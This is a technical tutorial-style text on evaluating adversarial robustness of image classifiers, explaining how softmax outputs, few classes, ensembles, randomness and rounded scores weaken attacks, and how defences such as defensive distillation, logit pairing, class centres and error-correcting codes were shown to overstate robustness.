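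## Fitting the attack to what the model returns

The attacks described so far use the logits of one fixed network. Some classifiers return probabilities instead, have only two classes, combine several networks, or give different outputs for the same input. An attack that ignores these differences can fail without an error message, making the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Softmax applied twice

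The cross-entropy function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, expects logits and applies softmax itself. If the network already ends in a softmax layer, the function treats the probabilities $p_i$ as logits and computes

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(p_i)}{\sum_j \exp(p_j)}$$

When softmax is applied to probabilities instead of logits, its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so its outputs can't differ by much. With ten classes, even a completely certain network gets a top value of only $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.232.

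| Classes | Highest possible $q_i$ | Lowest possible loss | Highest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 1.461 | 2.461 |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 5.909 | 6.909 |

The symptom, easy to spot in a log file, is that a ten-class network's cross-entropy never falls below 1.46, even on images it classifies correctly with full confidence.

The narrow range would hardly change PGD's sign steps. The doubled loss equals $-p_y + \log \sum_j \exp(p_j)$, and with ten classes the second term only varies between 2.403 and 2.461. The attack therefore almost maximises $-p_y$, which has the same gradient direction as ordinary cross-entropy. For logits (5, 3, 1), the gradient is (−0.083, 0.073, 0.010) for the doubled loss and (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) for ordinary cross-entropy.

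Returning probabilities does more harm to margin losses. When the correct class's logit is 20 above the runner-up's, the C&W loss on logits still gives the two classes weights of −1 and 1. If the same loss receives probabilities, the gradient passes back through the softmax layer, which shrinks both weights to about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, and 32-bit rounding can turn the correct class's weight into zero. The softmax layer also makes DLR depend on the scale of the logits. Switching to C&W or DLR to escape saturation therefore helps little if the network still returns probabilities.

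The best repair is to remove the softmax layer and attack the logits. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can pass the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits minus a term that is the same for every class, so cross-entropy, C&W and DLR have the same values on them as on the logits. This fails when a probability has been rounded to zero, because its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding a small constant such as $10^{-12}$ avoids the infinity, but then the loss is nearly the same for a logit lead of 30 as for a lead of 60.

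Since September 2021, AutoAttack has included a check for this fault. It prints a warning if all the output values for a batch of images lie between 0 and 1 and each image's values sum to 1. The attack then continues, so a user who doesn't read the warning can still publish the result. Other libraries rely on the user to specify the output type. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a `use_logits` setting in its wrapper for Keras networks, and older versions of Foolbox had a `predicts` setting that could be "logits" or "probabilities". Choosing the wrong value for either setting causes the same fault.

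*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates part of this work. Its program tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, such as a redundant softmax, and tries each loss on both logits and probabilities. It uses the altered network only to create candidate images, which it then tests on the original. One of the 24 defences tested included Reverse Sigmoid, a layer that distorts the output probabilities to make a network harder to copy. This defence had 15.27% robust accuracy against AutoAttack but 5.24% against the program, mainly because the program removed that layer.

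Probabilities are sometimes the right thing to attack. Another of the defences rejects images when the network's confidence is low, so an adversarial example has to be confident as well as wrong. The defence's robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, which doesn't optimise for confidence, 39.54% under a sequence of three attacks that the program found, and 26.87% under a sequence of eight. One of the attacks in these sequences maximised a margin between probabilities. The sequences also differ from AutoAttack in other ways, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the loss.

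### Two or three classes

DLR divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so it needs at least three classes. Targeted DLR needs at least four because its denominator also uses the fourth-largest logit. With DLR's denominator, the targeted loss would stay at −1 whenever the target ranked third, regardless of the pixel values, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

With only two classes, no formula can rescue DLR's main advantage. A loss that ignores the overall level of the logits can depend only on $z_1 - z_2$. If it also ignores scale, it can depend only on the sign of that difference, which is the predicted class itself and has no useful gradient. Dropping DLR from the attack suite avoids the error message but leaves a weaker test. The sensible substitute is the numerator alone, which is the C&W loss. (Some two-class networks return a single number $s$ and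 turn it into a probability with a sigmoid. An attack can treat these as having the logits $s$ and 0.)

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) made this substitution in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, when they attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The classifiers label images of 40 by 50 pixels as "mark" or "non-mark". The researchers trained six kinds, from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to vision transformers with about 57 million. None had defences against attack. One greyscale training set, Gray-B, contained 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles. The other, Gray-C, added 423,703 artificial borderline marks.

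The task is so easy that several networks became extremely confident. Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD with cross-entropy on 500 marks and 500 non-marks and checked whether each image's gradient was zero at every pixel. For ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, all 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step.

They traced the zero gradients to the last layer by comparing two borderline marks. The first had logits of 49.218 and −48.582 and a zero gradient, while the second had logits of 18.516 and −18.059 and a nonzero gradient. They write that the smaller probability for the first mark underflows to zero. Its true value is about $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$, which the full 32-bit format can store, so their hardware or software probably treats numbers this small as zero. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic.

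Another symptom is robust accuracy above the expected 0% when the attacker may change the pixels without limit. In this setting, ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C kept 16.6% accuracy under both PGD and MIM, a similar attack with momentum, and 64.4% under APGD, which is usually stronger. The next table compares APGD on cross-entropy with APGD on the modified DLR loss, which has no denominator.

| Network, training set | 8/255: cross-entropy | 8/255: modified DLR | 64/255: cross-entropy | 64/255: modified DLR | 255/255: cross-entropy | 255/255: modified DLR |
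|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | 82.5% | 82.4% | 49.8% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | 30.4% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| CaiT, Gray-C | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 0% | 0% |

With two classes, cross-entropy is $\log(1 + \exp(-m))$, where $m$ is the logit margin. It always rises when the margin falls, and its gradient points in the same direction as that of the C&W loss. With exact arithmetic, APGD would therefore take identical steps on both losses from the same starting point. Apart from small differences due to random starts, the gaps in the table must come from rounding.

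The counts of zero gradients agree with this. On SimpleCNN trained on Gray-C, 498 of the 500 marks and none of the non-marks had a zero gradient at the first step, and 49.8% of the images survived APGD at 64/255. On ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, 17.9% of the 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step, close to the 16.6% that survived PGD. These zero gradients don't fully explain why 64.4% survived APGD. APGD's first steps are larger and may move some images into regions where the gradient is zero.

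At 8/255, the limit below which Mahmood and colleagues considered changes to a digital image unnoticeable, the two losses give similar results on most of these networks, but they give 30.4% and 0% on ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C. A test without a limit can therefore reveal a faulty attack, but it doesn't show how wrong the figure is at the limit of interest.

The digital figures also don't carry over directly to paper. After Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned the altered blank bubbles and passed them through a noise-removing network, ResNet-20 classified 98.4% of them correctly at 8/255, up from 0% before printing. But even a low success rate could matter in an election. In their example, the race has a two-point margin and 12% of voters leave it blank, so fooling the classifier on one altered bubble in ten is enough to reverse the result.

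### Imbalanced gradients

The C&W loss has two terms, the highest wrong logit and minus the correct logit. An attack can raise the loss through either, but if one has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction of nearly every step. Researchers call this imbalanced gradients. It can make the attack fail when the dominant term soon stops improving and the other would have led to a misclassification.

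Suppose an attacker controls one quantity $\eta$ between −1 and 1, starting from 0. The runner-up's logit is $1 - 1.5\eta$. The correct class's logit is $2 - 5\eta$ for $\eta$ between −0.05 and 0.1, and stays constant on either side of that range.

| $\eta$ | Correct logit | Runner-up's logit | C&W loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | wrong |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | right |
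| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.85 | −0.65 | right |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | right |

At the start, the correct logit contributes +5 to the gradient and the runner-up contributes −1.5. The sum is +3.5, so the attack moves right. Beyond 0.1 the correct logit stops falling and the gradient becomes −1.5, so the attack moves back left. It ends up near 0.1, although every adversarial example lies far to the left.

Rescaling the logits can't help here, because it multiplies both terms equally. Targeting the runner-up doesn't help either, since the targeted loss contains the same two terms. A random start to the left of −0.05 would succeed, but good starting points may be much rarer in images with thousands of pixels.

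The margin decomposition attack first maximises only one of the margin loss's two terms, then continues from the resulting image with the full loss. Across restarts, it alternates which term it maximises first. In the example, raising only the runner-up's logit moves $\eta$ to −1, where the image is already adversarial.

Margin decomposition can fail because a single logit, unlike the full margin, changes when the network adds the same amount to every logit. That amount may depend on the image. If the network in the example added $1.5\eta$ to both logits, every prediction and margin would stay the same, but the runner-up's logit would be 1 everywhere. An attack that tried to raise only that logit would have a gradient of zero, and one that lowered only the correct logit would still end at 0.1. Margin decomposition is worth adding to an attack suite as another way to search, but its failure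 is therefore only weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. Although softmax never changes the class a single network predicts, an ensemble can predict different classes depending on whether it averages logits or probabilities.

Suppose three networks classify an image as cat or dog, with (cat, dog) logits of (20, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 3). Averaging the logits gives (6.67, 2), so the ensemble predicts "cat", but averaging the probabilities gives (0.365, 0.635), so it predicts "dog". The results differ because averaging logits lets one network with large logits override the other two, while averaging probabilities limits each network's contribution to a third of the total. The evaluator has to count successes using the ensemble's own averaging rule.

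The attack's search can combine the networks in an ensemble by a different rule from the one the ensemble uses. Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of two networks, and one of them gives the correct class a logit margin of 30. That network alone keeps the average probability of the correct class at about 0.5 or higher, so the attack has to change that network's output. But its probabilities are saturated, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the averaged output. Averaging the two networks' logit margins for the search avoids this problem.

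Aiming all the networks at the same wrong class also helps. Three networks might each give the correct class a probability of 0.4, a different wrong class 0.5, and the other two wrong classes 0.05 each. Every network is then wrong, but the average is 0.4 for the correct class and 0.2 for each wrong one, so the ensemble is right.

### Classifiers with random outputs

Some defences add random noise or choose a random transformation each time they classify an image, so a single gradient describes only one random draw. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD in three of their nine tests of randomised defences. They also modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it lowered the attack's target loss on average over 20 runs.

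Cross-entropy beat untargeted DLR in all nine tests. The table shows the six tests run at 8/255. JEM is a classifier trained to model the images as well as their labels. The number after its name is how many noisy refinement steps it applies to an image before classifying it.

| Defence | APGD on cross-entropy | APGD on DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' ensemble | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% |
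| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, without it | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| JEM-0 | 7.19% | 12.63% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 9.15% | 13.85% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 11.69% | 15.88% | 9.92% |

DLR's formula fits the earlier explanation that a new random draw can undo a narrow misclassification. Suppose two wrong classes have logits of 3.1 and 3.05, the correct class has 3.0 and all the others are far lower. The correct class ranks third, so the numerator and denominator of DLR are both 0.1 and the loss is exactly 1. The loss stays at 1 while the correct class ranks third, so its gradient is zero and the attack stops. A random increase of a little over 0.1 in the correct logit would then restore the right answer. Cross-entropy still gives the correct class a weight of −0.68 here and keeps lowering its logit.

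But randomness probably doesn't fully explain the JEM results. Croce and Hein made the adversarial examples on JEM-0 without averaging gradients, because its random part has little influence, and reused them on JEM-1 and JEM-10. The advantage of cross-entropy is 5.4 points on JEM-0, 4.7 on JEM-1 and 4.2 on JEM-10. Since the advantage is largest on JEM-0, where randomness matters least, cross-entropy must have produced the stronger attack even on a nearly deterministic network. A test with C&W would help separate the causes, because C&W doesn't stop when the correct class ranks third.

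FAB does badly on random classifiers because it returns images at or very near the decision boundary, where a small variation can bring back the correct class. FAB left JEM-1 with 62.71% accuracy.

Randomness also makes successes harder to count. Suppose a classifier is wrong about an image in 10% of runs. An attack that checks the image once at each of 100 steps has a 99.997% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and counting that as a success underestimates robustness. If the attack instead stops at the mistake, saves the image and classifies it again later, the answer will probably be correct, and the evaluation will overestimate robustness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, attribute AutoAttack's weak performance on random outputs to judging each image by a single run. A better procedure is to classify each final image many times with fresh random numbers and report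 the average accuracy.

AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised classifiers, but users can easily fail to choose it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that AutoAttack's attacks, including FAB, failed against a simple randomised ensemble, and attributes this to gradient masking. AutoAttack printed only what the paper calls an "easy-to-miss warning".

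Choosing the right version isn't always enough either. Yao and colleagues tested two defences that rotate each image by a random amount. AutoAttack's random version reduced robust accuracy to 49.53% on one and 22.29% on the other. Their own program, using settings that needed more computation and a wider choice of attacks and losses, reduced it to 41.99% and 13.45%.

### When only scores or labels are available

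An outside attacker may be able to send images to a classifier without seeing its weights or gradients. Square Attack is designed for this case. It makes a random change to a square of pixels and keeps the change only if the new scores improve the loss.

An attack that uses the logit margin works equally well with logits or unrounded probabilities, provided that it takes the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a change lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.30 and that of the runner-up from 0.30 to 0.15, with the rest going to other classes. The probability margin falls from 0.20 to 0.15 but the logit margin rises from 0.51 to 0.69, so an attack that uses the probability margin accepts the change, while one that uses the logit margin rejects it.

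Lacking gradients weakens an attack more than having probabilities instead of logits does. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack left 53.10% robust accuracy after 5,000 queries, while APGD on targeted DLR left 44.28%. An evaluator who can use only scores should expect a looser upper bound on robust accuracy.

Rounding the probabilities can remove the feedback altogether. If the correct class's lead over the runner-up falls from 9 to 8.5, the runner-up's probability rises from 0.00012 to 0.00020. A classifier that rounds to three decimals returns 1.000 and 0.000 both times, so Square Attack measures no improvement and discards a useful change. The table gives the lead above which the runner-up's probability rounds to zero, assuming the other classes have negligible probabilities.

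| Decimals returned | All leads above this look the same |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 14.5 |

Below these values, the attacker gets feedback again, but only in steps. With three decimals, all leads between about 6.5 and 7.6 give a rounded runner-up probability of 0.001. Near a lead of 3, a change of about 0.02 in the lead is enough to alter the last digit. Rounding therefore hinders the attack most on images with large leads. A defender could strengthen this effect by multiplying all the logits by ten, which would not change any predictions.

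If the classifier returns only its predicted label, Square Attack gets no feedback until an image is misclassified, so it can only guess. Attacks designed for labels start across the decision boundary, with an image that the classifier labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else. They move this image towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two images locates a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the distance between them in ten queries. The attacks then try small random changes near that point to estimate the boundary's orientation, and repeat the process from a closer image. They succeed if they bring a misclassified image within the perturbation limit.

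An evaluator who has the network should attack its logits directly, even if the public will see only labels. Rounding or hiding the scores makes adversarial examples harder to find through the public interface but does not remove them, and an attacker may still find them by attacking a similar network and transferring the resulting images.

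## Judging a defence that changes the output layer or its training target

Some defences leave most of the network unchanged and alter its last step: the softmax temperature, the size of the logits, the loss used in training or how the outputs represent classes. This may move the decision boundary further from the test images, or it may only make the scores harder for an attack to use.

To tell these apart, an evaluator needs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who knows how it works and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

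### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that works through the softmax temperature:

1. Train a network with the softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 100.
2. Run it on every training image and save the probabilities it gives at that temperature. These are the soft labels.
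3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

A soft label might give a handwritten digit a 0.6 probability of being a 7 and a 0.4 probability of being a 1. Papernot and colleagues argued that training on ordinary labels makes a network overconfident. A network trained on soft labels, they argued, also learns which classes resemble each other, so it should respond more smoothly to small changes in the image.

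The reported gains were large. The success rate of a targeted attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack uses shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. The average minimum number of input values the attacker had to change rose by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10, though this minimum is only the smallest number that this attack could find.

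Papernot and colleagues' own analysis gives a reason to doubt the defence. The second network matches the soft labels best when it reproduces the first network's probabilities exactly, so perfect distillation would not change the decision boundary. They acknowledge this and attribute the benefit to real training falling short of the optimum.

They also derived how the probabilities respond to a pixel:

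$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T}\sum_l p_l\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_l)$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this smaller, but a network trained with its logits divided by $T$ learns to make them about $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100. The gradients of the logits should grow in a similar proportion, which would cancel the $1/T$.

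The gradients disappear when the temperature returns to 1. Suppose that only two classes matter and that their logits, divided by 100, differ by 0.75. At temperature 100, the top probability is 0.679 and the gradient is usable. At temperature 1, the gap is 75 and the gradient is about $10^{30}$ times smaller. The decision boundary is in the same place at both temperatures, so a gradient reduction as large as the reported one can occur without any added robustness.

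### How the distilled networks fell

Papernot and colleagues originally tested the distilled network with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks a few pixels whose gradients most favour the target class and makes them fully black or fully white. They ran the attack on the network's softmax probabilities, whose gradients mostly round to zero.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, without changing the network's weights. With that change and two smaller ones, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images at temperature 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison slightly favours the ordinary network, because they had tuned the attack for distilled ones. Even so, the results provide no evidence that distillation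 made the network more robust.

Division by $T$ probably accounts for nearly all of the recovery. One smaller change was to choose pixels by adding the gain in the target's score to the total fall in the others, instead of multiplying them. Probabilities sum to one, so these two amounts are equal, and both rules rank the useful pixels in the same order. The other change, searching one pixel at a time instead of in pairs, mainly reduced computation.

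Using logits does not by itself repair an attack. JSMA as first published used logits, and that version also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner explain that it failed because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 and another class's by 15, JSMA leaves the pixel unchanged, even when the other class has no chance of being predicted.

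They add that distillation magnifies this fault by enlarging the logits. This is incomplete, because multiplying every logit by 100 would not change which pixels the rule picks. The distilled network's logits must also differ in pattern from the ordinary network's. Either way, the remedy is a loss that tracks the classifier's decision, such as the logit margin.

Carlini and Wagner used that margin in their larger study of attacks and got every image classified as a randomly chosen target class, with or without distillation. The table gives the average change needed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

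| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $\ell_2$ norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $\ell_\infty$ norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the three distances nearly doubled, so the boundary may have moved somewhat. Since the table compares single networks, the difference could also come from chance in training. Either way, the distilled network's average distance to a randomly chosen class is 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual limit of 8/255.

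Their clearest evidence comes from varying the training temperature. In the original work, JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range of temperatures and measured the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their $\ell_2$ attack. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05, so temperature had almost no effect on the distance to the boundary, despite its large effect on the weak JSMA attack.

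They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by a set margin, and tested them on a second network. Nearly all of them transferred to another ordinary network at a margin of about 20, but a distilled network required a margin of 40. Distillation therefore made transfer harder but did not prevent it, and a successful transfer shows that the distilled network is vulnerable even if its gradients are masked.

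*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stops FGSM, the single-step attack. Dividing the logits by $T$ gives FGSM usable gradients again, but the distilled network still resists it, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain why. However, FGSM is a weak test of a defence. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, it reached a random target on only 42% of MNIST images even on the undistilled network.

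### The reply from distillation's inventors

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accept that attackers can evade the original defence. They say the early attacks failed because of gradient masking, and propose a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

The variant runs the first network 20 times on each training image, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how much the logits vary. It then trains the second network with an extra "outlier" class. An image whose logits varied a lot gets a label that splits the probability between the correct class and the outlier class. This training is meant to make the second network assign adversarial examples to the outlier class.

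On MNIST the variant had a clean accuracy of 97.28%, against 98.41% for an ordinary network. It correctly classified or flagged a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA images with an $\ell_2$ change below 4, but a Carlini–Wagner-type attack could still evade it at some settings. Adversarial examples made on other networks fooled it about as often as those made on the variant itself. Papernot and McDaniel reasonably take this as evidence against gradient masking. They also call the evaluation preliminary, and none of the three existing attacks they used was built for the new method.

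An evaluator should still check this variant for saturation, because its training loss includes a penalty on the logit margin with a constant of 40. As printed, the penalty has no effect when the correct class leads, and it rewards a wrong class for leading by more than 40, so the formula presumably contains a misprint. If the intended penalty pushes correct classes towards a lead of 40, the logits could again become large enough for probabilities to round to 1, even though the temperature never changes.

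### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Distillation enlarges the logits, whereas a family of defences that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018 restrains them. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the logits of an image $x$ and those of its attacked copy $x'$:

$$L_{\text{training}} + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two other versions take less computation because they use no attacked images during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits directly.

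Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack from 1.5% to 27.9%. Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for more steps against a network trained this way, and its accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues then concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing only make adversarial examples harder to find. They thought adversarial logit pairing may give some real robustness, but much less than Kannan and colleagues claimed.

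Both re-evaluations succeeded mainly because their searches were more thorough, so the loss was not the main fault. Rounding is also an unlikely cause, because squeezing keeps the logits small. Small logits can still weaken a cross-entropy attack by spreading its weight over many wrong classes, as they seem to do in GAIRAT. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the search, an evaluator can change the loss while holding the number of steps fixed, then change the number of steps while holding the loss fixed. Croce and Hein cite work by Mosbach and colleagues as evidence that the step size also strongly affects PGD's results.

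A 2019 defence by Pang and colleagues shows how much the attack's search settings alone can matter. It trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading probability differently over the wrong classes. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked this ensemble and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For the ensemble, they used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.01 and changed the attack one piece at a time.

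| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of a tenth of the limit | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| The same, followed by a different attack that moves along the decision boundary | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

All the gains down to 7% came from changing the step size, the number of steps and the number of attempts. The original attack had little chance of working because its ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, could move a pixel by at most the limit. A pixel that started at the bottom of its allowed range could therefore only get back to its original value.

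### Fixed class centres

An ordinary last layer learns a list of weights for each class. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, another paper by Pang and colleagues, from 2020, each class instead gets a fixed point $\mu_k$, its centre. Training pulls the features $h$ of each image towards the centre of its own class by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert h - \mu_y\rVert^2$$

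The classifier predicts the class whose centre is nearest. It computes probabilities by applying softmax to the logits $z_k = -\lVert h - \mu_k\rVert^2$.

The distances look like a new kind of output, but they amount to an ordinary linear layer. The difference between two logits is

$$z_i - z_j = 2h\cdot(\mu_i - \mu_j) - \lVert\mu_i\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_j\rVert^2$$

The squared length of $h$ cancels, which leaves a linear layer with fixed weights $2\mu_k$ and constants $-\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$. Any extra robustness must therefore come from the features the network learns.

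Croce and Hein tested two networks from this paper on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. One was trained only with the new loss, and the other also had adversarial training.

| Evaluation | Class centres only | Class centres with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.52% | 80.89% |
| Robust accuracy reported by Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 55.0% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89.48% | 57.07% |
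| Square Attack | 35.82% | 49.73% |
| APGD on DLR, five restarts | 0.49% | 44.56% |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 0.00% | 43.50% |
| Full AutoAttack | 0.00% | 43.48% |

Without adversarial training, every test image had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit, but the cross-entropy attack found almost none of them. Square Attack, which is normally weaker than APGD, left accuracy 54 points lower than APGD did. An evaluator could have noticed this warning sign without knowing anything about the defence.

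Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit tended to be near 0 and the rest near −200. A gap of that size makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. Distillation causes a similar problem, so they tried the same remedy, dividing the logits by a large constant, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then attacked the centres directly by minimising, for each wrong class $t$, the squared distance $\lVert h - \mu_t\rVert^2$ to that class's centre. This left less than 0.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

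Geometry may explain why rescaling did so little. When nine wrong classes have almost equal logits, cross-entropy raises all nine about equally. If the ten centres are evenly spaced around the origin, this pushes the features straight away from the correct centre, and the prediction can't change until they reach the origin, where all ten classes tie. Moving the features towards one wrong centre instead takes them across the boundary halfway there, which is about 25% closer than the origin. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and the attack's success ultimately depends on how far the allowed pixel changes can move the features.

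Targeted DLR, which uses nothing specific to this defence, also reduced accuracy to zero, so a loss designed for the centres was not strictly necessary. Both attacks avoid saturation and aim at one wrong class at a time.

The three figures from cross-entropy or other standard attacks are also far apart: 31.4% in the original paper, 24% in Tramèr and colleagues' starting point and 89.48% under APGD. The settings differed, and the networks may have too, but a spread this wide among attacks that should be similar is itself a reason to distrust all three figures.

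### Error-correcting output codes

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence replaces the single classifier with a set of binary classifiers. Each class has a codeword made of zeros and ones, and each classifier learns to predict the digit at one position in the codeword. The defence then picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the combined outputs.

Suppose a defence uses 16 classifiers and any two codewords differ in at least eight positions. If three classifiers give the wrong answer, the outputs are still closest to the right codeword. An attacker must therefore find an alteration that fools at least four classifiers at once, although each has learned a different division of the classes. The defence relies on such alterations being rare.

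The paper reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. The second figure cannot be the true robust accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier without random components must give all these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of them.

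Verma and Swami had taken the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the limit grew. Tramèr and colleagues answer that accuracy should have fallen much further at such a large limit.

They found the cause in the code. Each classifier's raw score passed through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm of the combined outputs and applied softmax, and the cross-entropy attack took another logarithm. Rounding can remove the gradient at the sigmoid. If a raw score is 20, the sigmoid rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and its computed gradient can be exactly zero.

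This fault occurs earlier in the network than the one in distillation. A classifier whose sigmoid has saturated contributes nothing to the gradient. Changing how the attack uses the final scores, such as by switching to DLR or dividing the final logits, would not restore its contribution.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm that followed them, then applied the C&W loss to the resulting scores. This lowered accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, repeated each run five times from different starts, and kept any adversarial example found along the way. This lowered accuracy to below 5%.

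They contacted the authors of all 13 defences before publishing. Those of 12 replied and confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate.

### Gains that remain with adversarial training

Some changes to the training target hold up against stronger attacks when combined with adversarial training. TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, but it penalises differences between the network's probabilities, rather than its logits, for an image and an attacked copy. Mao and colleagues' method trains the network to keep the features of attacked images close to those of their own class, an idea related to class centres. Croce and Hein tested both methods on the same network design as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with almost identical perturbation limits.

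| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Mao and colleagues | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |

Each figure fell by about three points under AutoAttack, and the order stayed the same. TRADES kept a nine-point advantage over standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was about two points lower. A defence that has moved the decision boundary should show this pattern.

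The new training target may not account for all nine points. Rice and colleagues studied overfitting in adversarial training and stopped training before the network overfit. With ordinary adversarial training, their network reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above TRADES, though it was also larger than the TRADES network. A fair test would use the same network, training schedule and data for both targets.

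The class-centre defence lacks such a comparison. Its adversarially trained version scored 43.48% on a fairly small network, while a different small network with a fast form of adversarial training scored 43.21%. The class-centre loss alone gave no robustness, so adversarial training could account for all of the 43.48%.

Tramèr and colleagues give a baseline for mixup inference, a defence that blends each image with several others and averages the predictions. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 57%. Their attack reduced this to 43.9%, while the same kind of adversarial training without the blending gave 42.5%. The defence may therefore add 1.4 points, far less than a reader would have expected from the original figure alone.

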